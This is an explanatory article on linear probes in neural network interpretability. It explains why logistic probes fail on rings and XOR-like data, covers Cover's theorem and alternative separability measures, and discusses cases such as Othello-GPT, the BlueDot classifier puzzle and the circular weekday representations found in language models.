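# Linear probes and class separability: what they miss, and what nonlinear measures show instead

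## What does a linear probe measure, and when are two classes separable?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what the network represents at a given stage of its computation. The network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers, and those between the input and output are called hidden layers. For every input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. A vector with 2,048 entries can be treated as a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Each point has the label of its input, such as sarcastic or sincere, and the probe divides the space with a flat boundary called a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The probe's accuracy is the share of points that fall on the correct side.

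Many researchers interpret that accuracy as the degree to which the layer separates the classes. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026), a study of how transformers (the design behind most language models) arrange their activations, treats it as the amount of class information that a representation encodes. This interpretation fails when the classes lie well apart but a flat boundary can't divide them. For example, two classes of equal size might be spread evenly around circles with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 2. Another example is the pattern known as XOR, in which one class forms tight clusters at (1,1) and (−1,−1) and the other at (1,−1) and (−1,1). A circle of radius 1.5 separates the rings perfectly, and the sign of the product of the two coordinates separates the clusters, but no straight line can separate the classes in either example.

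### The probing procedure

Probing starts with a finished network whose weights the researcher freezes, so that nothing in the fitting of the probe can change the network. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, give a current recipe for language models. They run each labelled text through the frozen model and keep, at every layer, the activation vector of the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). About 64% of the texts serve for training, 16% for validation and 20% for the final test. They rescale each coordinate by its mean and spread on the training texts alone, so that nothing about the test texts leaks into the fit. Then they fit a logistic regression, which converts an activation vector $h$ into a probability for the positive class:

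$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ minimise the average of $\log(1+e^{-y(w\cdot h+b)})$ over the training texts plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large weights, where $y$ is +1 or −1. Gao and colleagues pick the $\lambda$ that does best on the validation texts, refit on the training and validation texts together, and score the result on the test texts. The hyperplane is the set of points where $w\cdot h+b=0$.

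The penalty and the held-out texts are both needed because activation vectors of language models often have about as many dimensions as there are labelled examples, or more. In $p$ dimensions, a hyperplane can split $p+1$ points in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on) under any labelling, even a random one. Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore weak evidence about the layer. Once a hyperplane splits the training set without error, scaling up the weights also keeps lowering the loss, so the fit never converges without a penalty.

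Gao and colleagues got a test accuracy of 96.5% for sarcasm and 79.0% for hate speech at the best layer of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The 79.0% could have several very different explanations.

### Alain and Bengio's proposal

Linear probing got its name and much of its popularity from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio worked with image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. They chose linear classifiers for two reasons. First, the last layer of such a network is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the activations just before it towards a form that a hyperplane can split, and a linear probe on an earlier layer shows how near its activations already are to that form. Second, fitting a linear classifier with the usual loss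 is a convex problem, which means every local minimum is a global one, so the result does not depend on a lucky training run. Colleagues had several times suggested probes with more than one layer, but Alain and Bengio thought this premature because fitting such probes is not a convex problem.

Alain and Bengio's probes did better at deeper layers, even though no layer can contain more information about the input or its label than the layer before it. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. They concluded that depth makes information easier to use without adding any, and illustrated the point with a photograph of a lion beside the raw bytes of the file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person would recognize the lion only in the photograph.

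In their best-known experiment, Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe at the input misclassified 99% of the validation images, a probe after the first block of layers 94%, and a probe after the last block 31%. The error fell partly because the later probes had more inputs. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel of a layer into one number, which left three numbers per image at the input and 2,048 at the last block. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks that all had 1,024 channels, where the number of inputs cannot explain the drop.

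The four clusters show how a layer can discard information and still help a linear probe. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes $(x_1+x_2)^2$. It outputs about 4 for the clusters at (1,1) and (−1,−1) and about 0 for the other two. Its output doesn't distinguish (1,1) from (−1,−1), but a threshold at 2 separates the classes. A layer can also make classes separable without training. Xu, Yaras and colleagues prove in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2026) that a wide enough layer with random weights and squared outputs will, with high probability, make classes linearly separable when each class lies on its own low-dimensional flat sheet through the origin. The four clusters are close to the simplest case, where each class lies on one of two lines that cross at the origin.

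Alain and Bengio found that probe accuracy rises almost perfectly monotonically with depth, but later work found less regular patterns. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) reports that in image networks most of the gain comes in the early layers (about five of the twelve in one plain network), after which accuracy nearly stops rising. In language models, the last layer is often not the best. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that an intermediate layer beat it on nearly all of 32 text tasks. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that scores on classification tasks rise, dip around mid-depth and recover near the last layer.

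Probe accuracy is sometimes too close to its maximum to rank layers or checkpoints. For example, *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports a median probe accuracy of 0.653 on an untrained language model and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint.

### Two definitions of separability

*Sparsity-Probe* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2021) defines two sets of points as linearly separable if their convex hulls do not intersect. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region without dents that contains it; in the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For finite sets, this definition is equivalent to the existence of a hyperplane with one class on each side. Such a hyperplane also has one hull on each side. Conversely, if the hulls do not intersect, the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the shortest segment between them separates the classes. Neither of the two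 standard examples is linearly separable. The hull of the outer ring is the whole disc of radius 2, which contains the inner ring. The hulls of the two cluster classes are thin strips along the two diagonals, and they intersect at the origin.

Ben-Shaul and Dekel call sets non-linearly separable if each one fits inside a region with a smooth boundary and no two of these regions overlap. The rings meet this definition because a disc of radius 1.4 contains one class and the band between radius 1.6 and radius 2.4 contains the other. The clusters also meet it, with a small disc around each.

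The trouble is that everything else passes as well, as long as the data are finite and no point carries two labels. Let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between any two distinct points in the data. Since there are finitely many points, $\delta$ is greater than zero. Draw a ball of radius $\delta/3$ around every point. Two centres are at least $\delta$ apart and the two radii add up to only $2\delta/3$, so no two balls touch. The region for a class is the collection of balls around its points. Its boundary is a set of separate spheres, which is smooth, and it meets no other class's region. (If a region must be in one piece, thin corridors can join the balls in any space of two or more dimensions.)

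This construction doesn't depend on the network or on what the labels mean, so it works even for an untrained network and random labels. It fails only if the layer maps two inputs with different labels to exactly the same activation vector. Some curved boundary therefore almost always separates the classes, so testing whether one exists is not a useful measurement.

The informative question is how simple the boundary between two classes can be, and each measure defines complexity differently. A linear probe allows only a hyperplane. A polynomial probe measures complexity by degree, the highest power or product of coordinates in its formula. Ben-Shaul and Dekel's Sparsity-Probe measures how quickly the corrections shrink as decision trees approximate the labels. Other measures use distances between points, the number of pieces and holes in each class, or how many classes fit into a given number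 of dimensions. Every method requires some choice about complexity, including an older one that maps the activations into a new space with a kernel (a function that scores the similarity of two points) and then applies a linear test there. Ben-Shaul and Dekel object that the linear test always succeeds if the new space has enough dimensions, so the researcher still has to limit complexity by choosing how many dimensions to allow.

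### Four quantities behind one score

The 79.0% for hate speech is the accuracy of one fitted probe. The best half-space accuracy, the highest that any hyperplane could reach on those activations, may be higher, and the best accuracy of any classifier, including nonlinear ones, may be higher still. None of these accuracies shows whether the network uses the distinction.

The way a linear probe is fitted can lower its score by several points. Averaged over all layers of the same Llama model, the hate-speech probes of Gao and colleagues reached 71.0% with a fixed penalty and 77.4% with a tuned one. Both sets of probes were linear and used the same activations, so the hyperplanes that gave the higher score were also available to the fixed-penalty probes.

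In principle the loss of accuracy can be far worse, since logistic regression minimises a smooth substitute for the number of errors. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, construct an example on a line. In it, 45% of the points are at 0.01 with a positive label and 45% are at −0.01 with a negative one. Another 5% are at −1 with a positive label, and the last 5% are at +1 with a negative one. A threshold at zero, with positive predictions to the right, classifies 90% of the points correctly. Logistic regression learns the reverse and classifies only the distant 10% correctly. Those points determine the direction because, at any moderate weight, each point near zero adds about log 2 (0.69) to the loss whichever way the boundary faces. Ben-David and colleagues prove that such examples exist for every convex loss.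 This extreme case is easy to spot, since reversing the predictions restores 90% accuracy. But if a few distant points reduce accuracy only to 60%, say, the result looks just like that of a layer with poorly separated classes.

The best half-space accuracy can be hard to compute. If some hyperplane splits the data perfectly, linear programming finds one efficiently. If none does, the problem can be much harder. Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues (2010) recount in *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* that it is NP-hard to find a hyperplane that does noticeably better than 50%, even when one exists that is correct on nearly all the points. That result concerns worst-case data in many dimensions. In the plane, a computer can try every line that splits the points differently, so it can find the exact figure for the rings and the clusters.

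The best accuracy any classifier can reach is only meaningful for fresh inputs from the same source, because on a finite sample a classifier that draws a small ball around each point always gets 100%. On fresh inputs, the best accuracy is 100% for both standard examples. For hate speech it may be lower, because human judges disagree on some labels and no classifier can match them all. Unlike linear probe accuracy, the best possible accuracy can never rise from layer to layer. Each later layer is a function of an earlier one, so any classifier on the later layer can also be written as a classifier on the earlier one. Probe accuracy rose in ResNet-50 because the classes became easier to separate with a hyperplane.

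The reading in *TGO-III* breaks down here, and researchers disagree about remedies. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that some want the simplest possible probe, so that a success can be attributed to the representation, while others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information present. The two groups are trying to measure different quantities. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues prefer simple probes, with checks such as control tasks (tasks with arbitrary labels). They also consider it a misuse of probing to conclude from low probe accuracy that information is not encoded.

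A probe's accuracy cannot show whether or not the network uses a distinction, because that is a question about cause and effect. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports probes that told three kinds of reasoning apart with 100% accuracy in a language model. However, the format of the tasks entirely explained the separation, and interventions on the activations found no link to how the model reasoned. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studies a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers broke the activations down into features, which are recurring directions in activation space, and deleted some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped that answer on 13 to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for features that ranked high for the probe alone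 and 1% for random features.

The opposite error is to conclude from a probe's low accuracy, as on the rings or the four clusters, that the network doesn't use the distinction between the classes. Suppose a hidden layer contains the four clusters and a unit in the next layer computes $(x_1+x_2)^2$. A logistic probe on the hidden layer scores about 50%, but the network's output may depend entirely on that distinction.

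## Why does a linear probe fail on rings, spirals and interleaved clusters?

A logistic probe scores about 50% on the four clusters because the two classes have the same mean position, the origin. The two rings share a mean as well. To see why this defeats the probe, start from one that ignores the activations. Its weights $w$ are zero, and its offset $b$ gives every point the same probability $q$, the share of positive examples in the data. Training can improve on this only if some small change in $w$ lowers the loss. The slope of the loss at this starting point is

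$$\nabla_w L=-q(1-q)(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means of the positive and negative classes. If the means coincide, the slope is zero. The loss is convex, so a place with zero slope is its minimum, and logistic regression returns $w=0$. The penalty on large weights changes nothing, because it is also smallest at zero. With classes of equal size, the fitted probe gives every point a probability of one half.

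This calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the classes or the gap between them. On a finite sample the two means differ slightly by chance, so the weights are tiny instead of zero. If the classes are equal in size, the resulting line runs close to the centre of the data. Any line through the centre of the rings classifies about half of each ring correctly, and a line through the centre of the clusters classifies one cluster of each class correctly. The score therefore stays near 50%.

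### The best line for the rings

Logistic regression does not find the best line here. Suppose a probe predicts "inner ring" for every point whose horizontal coordinate is at most $t$. As $t$ increases from 0, the number of inner points classified correctly rises faster than the number of outer points misclassified, because the outer ring spreads the same number of points over twice the width. Accuracy peaks at $t=1$, where the line touches the edge of the inner ring and every inner point is already classified correctly.

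At $t=1$ the probe classifies the whole inner ring correctly, plus the part of the outer ring that lies beyond the line. That part is an arc reaching 60° to either side of the horizontal axis, since $\cos 60°=1/2$, and it makes up a third of the ring. The accuracy is therefore $\frac12(1+\frac13)$, or two thirds. For rings of radius $r$ and $R$ the same argument gives

$$\text{best half-plane accuracy}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\arccos(r/R)}{\pi}\right)$$

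This never reaches 75%, however far apart the rings are. With radii of 1 and 100 it is 74.8%.

Activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where concentric spheres take the place of rings. The half-space that touches the inner sphere classifies 62.5% of points correctly in three dimensions and 53% in ten, and in a hundred it is barely better than guessing. A random point on a sphere of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions has coordinates of typical size $R/\sqrt d$. When $d$ is large, hardly any points of the outer sphere lie more than 1 from the centre in any given direction, so the half-space separates almost none of them from the inner sphere.

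A cut closer to the centre does better. Projected onto one direction, both spheres look like normal distributions around zero, with the outer one twice as wide. The best cut is about $1.36/\sqrt d$ from the centre, with 91% of the inner sphere on one side and 25% of the outer sphere on the other. As the dimension grows, the best half-space accuracy for radii 1 and 2 therefore falls from 67% in the plane to about 58% and levels off. It would approach 50% only if the two radii also approached each other. Logistic regression stays at 50% in any number of dimensions because the class means coincide.

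### Clusters and spirals

The best line for the four clusters gets 75% accuracy. The line $x_1+x_2=1$ does this by separating the cluster at (1,1) from the other three, which leaves the cluster at (−1,−1) on the wrong side. No line can do better. For any choice of one point from each cluster, no line separates the four points by class, so at least one is misclassified. Because this is true for every such choice, the average error over the whole dataset is at least 25%. XOR is the usual classroom example of a problem that a single-layer perceptron, an early neural network with a flat boundary, cannot solve. The textbook chapter *Linear Separability* compares it with AND, which is separable.

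Ben-Shaul and Dekel fitted linear probes to three artificial datasets in the plane: a spiral, a pair of circles, and a cloud of points with an inner and an outer class. None of the probes separated the classes. The spiral is also the hardest of the three to separate with a curved boundary. If two arms wind outwards from the same centre, with a radius that grows in proportion to the angle, and one arm is turned 180° relative to the other, a straight line through the centre changes class about four times for every full turn of the arms. On the rings, the line changes class only twice, from outer to inner and back. Any boundary that separates the classes has to cross the line at each of these changes. A circle crosses a line at most twice, so one circle can separate the rings but not the spiral. Arms of three turns need a boundary that crosses the line about 12 times, so a polynomial probe would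 need at least that degree.

A linear probe still scores higher on the spiral than on the rings. The outermost half-turns of the two arms lie on opposite sides of the centre and pull the class means slightly apart, so logistic regression can do better than chance. Its accuracy is about 58% if the points lie evenly along arms of three turns. Ranking datasets by probe accuracy would therefore make the spiral look better separated, although its boundary is far more complicated.

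### When a curve is no obstacle

Classes that lie along a curve can be easy for a linear probe. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a line through a circle always cuts off a run of neighbours. So a labelling of seven points on a circle is linearly separable exactly when the positive points are next to one another. Such a run can have one to six points and start at any of the seven, which makes 42 labellings. With the two in which all the points have the same label, 44 of the $2^7=128$ labellings are linearly separable. For $n$ points the count is $n^2-n+2$.

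When the days of the week lie in order around a circle, a linear probe can separate the weekend from the weekdays perfectly, because Saturday and Sunday are adjacent. It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days using the same points, and the best line classifies five of the seven correctly. A researcher who tested only the weekend would see 100% accuracy and might never suspect that the points form a circle.

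The figure of 44 is also the same for any seven points in the plane, provided no three are on a line. It comes from a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, of which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Let $C(p,N)$ be the number of labellings of $p$ points that some hyperplane through the origin can split in $N$ dimensions. The points must be in general position, so that no $N$ or fewer of them are linearly dependent. Now add one more point. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of the new set. It extends to two if a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(p,N-1)$ labellings of this kind, and

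$$C(p+1,N)=C(p,N)+C(p,N-1)$$

Repeating this step until only one point remains gives

$$C(p+1,N)=2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p}{i}$$

A probe's offset acts like a weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so a probe in the plane has $N=3$. If no three points lie on a line, the probe can separate $2(1+6+15)=44$ of the 128 labellings of seven points and $2(1+3+3)=14$ of the 16 labellings of four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the XOR pattern and the same pattern with the labels swapped.

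### When a linear probe scores too high

Cover's theorem also explains the opposite error, in which a hyperplane separates even randomly labelled points. If the points are in general position, a hyperplane can separate every labelling of up to $N$ points, where $N$ is the number of dimensions plus one. Most labellings remain separable well beyond that limit, and exactly half are separable at $2N$ points. In high dimensions, the fraction drops abruptly around $2N$. The last block of ResNet-50, the image network that Alain and Bengio probed, has 2,048 channels, so $N$ is 2,049. If a researcher labelled 3,900 images by coin flips, a hyperplane could separate them without error about 99.9% of the time. With 4,300 images, the chance would be about 0.1%. Real activation vectors may lie close to a surface of fewer dimensions, in which case the drop would come at a smaller number of images.

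A linear probe can overstate separability on its training points and understate it on new ones. Suppose 1,000 points from the two rings sit in a space of 2,048 dimensions, with a little random noise in every dimension. Some hyperplane then splits the two classes perfectly, so an unpenalised probe can reach 100% accuracy on its training points. On new points from the same rings, it scores about 50%. The training score is unrelated to the shape of the rings, and neither score shows that a simple curved boundary would separate them.

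### Measures that replace the probe

Since a fitted probe can fall well short of the best hyperplane, some researchers have tried to measure linear separability directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, work with the Minkowski difference of two classes $A$ and $B$, which is the set of all differences $a-b$ between a point of one class and a point of the other. The classes are linearly separable exactly when some direction $\omega$ has a positive product $\omega\cdot(a-b)$ for every pair. Their measure is the largest share of pairs for which any single direction achieves this:

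$$LS_*(A,B)=\max_{\omega}\frac{\#\{(a,b):\omega\cdot(a-b)>0\}}{|A|\,|B|}$$

AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best AUC that any direction can reach is 1 if the classes are linearly separable.

$LS_*$ is 0.5 on both standard examples, the rings and the interleaved clusters. Every point in a ring has an opposite point in the same ring, and every cluster has an opposite cluster in the same class. So for every pair $(a,b)$ there is a pair $(-a,-b)$, and the projection of its difference onto $\omega$ has the opposite sign. No direction can therefore order more than half of the pairs correctly.

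Finding the best direction is NP-hard in general, so Zhang and colleagues replace the count of pairs with quantities that are easier to handle. The one they plot, $LS_1$, adds up the signed lengths $\omega\cdot(a-b)$ over all pairs and divides the absolute value of the sum by the sum of the absolute lengths. Another, $LS_2$, uses squares and has an exact solution, but to save time in their experiments they instead project the points onto the line that joins the class means. The class means coincide for the rings and the clusters, so there is no such line, and both $LS_1$ and $LS_2$ are 0 in every direction. Fisher's linear discriminant, an older method that compares the gap between the means with the spread within the classes, gives 0 for the same reason.

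In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained eight kinds of network to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and computed the measures for the hidden layers after each of 100 passes through the data. $LS_1$ rose with the training accuracy and dipped at about the same times, and it was higher in layers nearer the output. The link with accuracy is close to true by definition for the last hidden layer, since the network ends in a linear classifier, but it is a real finding for the earlier layers. In one network, a first stage of training that ignored the labels made the hidden layers less linearly separable than the raw images, and a second stage that used the labels quickly reversed this. Zhang and colleagues also argue that wider and deeper networks are more likely to improve separability, but their theorem only gives an upper bound on the probability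 of an improvement, and they acknowledge that they could not derive a lower one. A version of the work later appeared in *Neural Networks*.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, treat the two classes differently. One class is the target, and the hyperplane must keep all of it on one side. Their measure, D-LSM (directional linear separability measure), counts how many points of the other class unavoidably end up on that side too:

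$$s(A,B)=1-\frac{1}{|A|}\min_{H\supseteq A}|B\cap H|$$

Here $A$ is the target, $B$ is the competing class, and $H$ ranges over all half-spaces that contain the whole target. A value of 1 means the classes are linearly separable. The value can be negative if the competing class is larger than the target. Wei and colleagues prove that some best half-space has a boundary that touches the target's convex hull, because a boundary that doesn't can move inwards until it does without adding any competitors to the half-space.

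With the inner ring as the target, the best half-plane is again the one bounded by the line at $t=1$. It contains two thirds of the outer ring, so D-LSM is $1-\frac23=\frac13$. With the outer ring as the target, any half-plane that contains the target also contains the whole disc of radius 2, including the inner ring, so D-LSM is 0. For the four clusters, D-LSM is ½ in both directions, because a half-plane that contains two opposite clusters can exclude only one of the other two. With classes of equal size, the half-space that gives a D-LSM of $s$ has an accuracy of $(1+s)/2$, so ⅓ and ½ correspond to 67% and 75%, the same best half-plane accuracies as before.

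Requiring every target point to be kept also makes D-LSM fragile. Suppose a line has 100 target points at 0, 100 competitors at 5 and one stray target point at 10. A threshold at 2.5 classifies all but one of the 201 points correctly, and $LS_*$ is 0.99. But D-LSM is 0.01, because any half-line that contains both 0 and 10 also contains the competitors.

### Linear steps and activation functions

Both measures stay the same under a one-to-one linear map, which keeps distinct points distinct. Zhang and colleagues state this for every linear map, but a map that flattens the data onto fewer dimensions can merge separable classes. A layer applies a linear map and then a nonlinear activation function to each coordinate, so if the linear map is one-to-one, any gain in linear separability must come from the activation function.

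Four ReLU units are enough to make the two rings linearly separable. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. If the units receive $x_1$, $-x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$, their outputs add up to $|x_1|+|x_2|$. This sum is at most 1.42 on the inner ring and at least 2 on the outer ring, so a threshold at 1.7 separates them. The best linear accuracy rises from 67% before the units to 100% after them. Wei and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which pairs of opposite coordinates cancel before the activation function and add up after it. In their test, D-LSM rose from 0.6 to 1 with three units.

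Wei and colleagues also applied D-LSM to a vision transformer, an image classifier with 12 blocks. They trained it on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet and tested each class against the other 199 on the full training set. An exact search was infeasible, so they computed a lower bound, which proves separability if it reaches 1. In the first block of the trained network, they could prove 7 classes separable before the activation function and 177 after it. From the third block on, they could prove 177 both before and after. To check the invariance, they carried each hyperplane across the linear step and compared which images fell on which side. Only 84 of 7.2 billion side assignments changed.

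When the same network had random weights and no training, about 65 classes could be proved linearly separable after the first activation function, and none could before it. A network that has seen no labels cannot have learned the classes, so much of this separability is probably due to the large number of dimensions, which makes a training set easier to separate, as Cover's theorem shows.

D-LSM and $LS_*$ avoid the failures of a badly fitted probe, but they still only consider hyperplanes. This limits them on a third dataset, where one class is spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1 and another, equally large, from −3 to 3. The best possible rule predicts the first class between −1 and 1 and the second class elsewhere. It correctly classifies all of the first class and two thirds of the second.

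| Measure | Two rings | Four clusters | Overlapping lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best half-space accuracy | 67% | 75% | 67% |
| $LS_*$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D-LSM, with each class as target in turn | 0.33 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.33 and 0 |
| Best accuracy of any classifier | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The rings and the overlapping lines get the same score on every linear measure. A circle of radius 1.5 separates the rings without error, but a third of the second class in the overlapping lines lies among the first, and no boundary of any shape can separate those points.

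## Do trained networks hold classes in shapes that a linear probe misses?

The two rings and the four clusters are drawings, but training sometimes produces similar shapes. In some trained networks, a nonlinear probe, which can have a curved boundary, predicts a label almost perfectly while a linear probe on the same activations does little better than guessing. Most of the clear cases come from small networks, awkwardly chosen labels, or activations that researchers had edited first. On ordinary labels in large language models, linear and nonlinear probes usually score about the same.

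### The BlueDot classifier

In 2026 BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, set a puzzle about a small text classifier. A ready-made language model first turns a short text into 384 numbers. A five-layer network then decides which of eight properties the text has, such as mentioning a food, mentioning a country or asking a question. It is more than 95% accurate on each property. BlueDot built the network so that its second hidden layer, which has 64 units, represents seven of the properties linearly and one in some other way. Solvers had to find the exception and describe its shape.

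One solver began by fitting a linear (logistic) probe and a small neural-network probe for each property. For seven of the properties, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487, no better than guessing, while the neural-network probe had an AUC of 0.987.

The solver then tried the simplest explanations. The best of 63 logical combinations of two other properties agreed with the "country" label on only 51% of the texts. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer mean, which would work if the country texts formed their own cluster, was right only 49.5% of the time. The length of the activation vector did better, with an AUC of 0.79, because texts that mention a country tend to have shorter vectors. This suggested that distance from the centre mattered, so the solver tried a quadratic probe, which is a logistic regression on the coordinates,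 their squares and their pairwise products. It had an AUC of 0.973 on the eight directions in which the activations vary most.

The coefficients of a quadratic probe also show which directions carry the signal. They form a symmetric matrix whose eigenvectors are the axes of the curved boundary and whose eigenvalues are the weights of those axes. Here one eigenvalue was more than three times as large as any other, and its axis was close to the linear probe's direction for "food", with a cosine similarity of 0.87 (1 means parallel). The squared projection onto the food direction, a single number per text, had an AUC of 0.976 for "country".

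The layer therefore encodes two unrelated properties along one line. Texts that mention a food lie on the positive side of zero and the others on the negative side. On each side, texts that mention a country lie closer to zero than the rest, so the order along the line is no country, country, country, no country. The four groups were almost equal in size (365 to 386 texts each), so the best single threshold for country gets about 75% right, the same as the best line on the four clusters. One threshold can separate the two country classes among the food texts, and another can separate them among the remaining texts, but with the classes the other way round, as in the XOR pattern.

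A second solver found that linear probes scored 0.99 on the first hidden layer, 0.43 on the second and 0.96 on the third. The third layer can undo the pattern by turning distance from zero into a separate coordinate, as the ReLU units did to make the two rings linearly separable. The puzzle shows that a network can work well even when a linear probe misses a feature in one of its layers, but not how common such features are, because BlueDot designed the network to contain this one.

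### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

Othello is a board game played with black and white discs on 64 squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to extend partial game transcripts with legal moves. The researchers trained probes on its activations to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were highly accurate and linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

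A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that changing the labels was enough to make linear probes work. The probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). After training on 3.5 million games, they had high accuracy on 1,000 new games by the fourth layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracy for all eight layers, rising from 90.8% at the first to 99.5% at the last three.

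This is the XOR pattern again. Black moves on odd turns and white on even turns, so a black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones. Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be +1 on odd turns and −1 on even ones. Then

$$\text{colour}=m\cdot t$$

with +1 for black and −1 for white. If a layer has one direction for $m$ and another for $t$, the discs form the four clusters, with black as one class and white as the other. A linear probe for $m$ classifies all four correctly. A linear probe for colour can get at most three right, but a nonlinear one can compute the product.

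The 2022 result was therefore correct about colour, but it was misleading about how the network represents the board. Nobody knows in advance which labels match the variables a network uses. A simple test is to split the data by a second variable and fit a linear probe on each part. Colour would be linearly readable on odd turns alone, just as "country" is among the food texts alone. Finding the right second variable is difficult.

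### Storing tokens by size

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) reports on networks trained to read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it. The networks use gated recurrent units, a common design for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep their memory in a single activation vector. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 units, learned to tell positions in the sequence apart only by magnitude, not by direction. The researchers compare this representation to an onion with one layer for each position, where any direction in activation space cuts across several layers.

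A toy version with a memory of one number shows why a linear probe fails. The first token adds +10 or −10 and the second adds +1 or −1, so the memory is 11, 9, −9 or −11. The sign of the memory gives the first token. The second token is +1 when the memory is 11 or −9, and −1 when it is 9 or −11, so its values alternate along the line. A logistic probe puts its threshold at zero and gets two of the four cases right, and the best possible threshold gets three. To read the second token exactly, a decoder has to identify the first and subtract its contribution. Splitting the data by the first token would also help here, but in a long sequence the researcher would have to split by every earlier token.

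The larger networks, with 128, 512 and 1,024 units, learned to store each position in its own linear subspace, although their representations were also compatible with the onion mechanism. Networks may therefore store positions by size mainly when they are short of dimensions. Language models have far more dimensions than these small networks, but they also have far more to store, so we can't tell from this result how often they store information by size.

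### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for shapes such as the weekday circle in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They grouped directions that pointed nearly the same way, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and inspected the resulting shape. In both models they found the days of the week and the months, each in order around a circle. In GPT-2 they also found the years of the twentieth century arranged this way.

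A two-dimensional shape might be two separate one-dimensional features, so Engels and colleagues tested whether each shape could be broken up. A shape can be broken up if some rotation gives two coordinates that vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or two parts that are never active together. A circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates are not independent, because knowing the horizontal one leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one. Engels and colleagues call these features linear in that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

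A linear probe can read some labels from such a circle and not others. As with the 44 separable labellings of seven points, a line in the plane of the circle separates the classes only if the members of each class are neighbours. For twelve months spaced evenly around a circle, this gives:

| Question about the month | Months with the answer yes | Best line |
|---|---|---|
| Is it between June and August? | 3 in a row | 12 of 12 |
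| Does its name contain an "r"? | 8 in a row, September to April | 12 of 12 |
| Does it have 31 days? | 7, scattered | 8 of 12 |
| Is its number even? | 6, alternating | 7 of 12 |

Answering "yes" for every month would get seven of the twelve right on the question about 31 days, and the line gets only one more. The question about the letter "r" has nothing to do with seasons, and a line separates the months perfectly only because the eight with an "r" in their names happen to be adjacent.

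These limits apply inside the plane of the circle, but a probe normally works on the whole activation vector. If the seven days also differ in other directions, their centres may span six dimensions, in which case a hyperplane can separate any subset of the centres from the rest. A linear probe on the full layer might then separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, provided the differences outside the plane are large enough compared with the variation between texts about the same day.

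*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) questions whether the circle is continuous. It found seven separate states arranged in a circle in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. In Llama-3.1-8B, the centres of neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. Adding a time of day to the sentence moved the activation vector by at most 6.3° towards a neighbouring day, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Activations for weekdays in natural text also clustered at the seven days and left the arcs between them empty.

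For a probe, the circle of days is closer to seven tight clusters than to a ring. The time of day has its own axis, at 88° to the plane of the weekdays, so a linear probe could probably separate early hours from late ones without using the circle.

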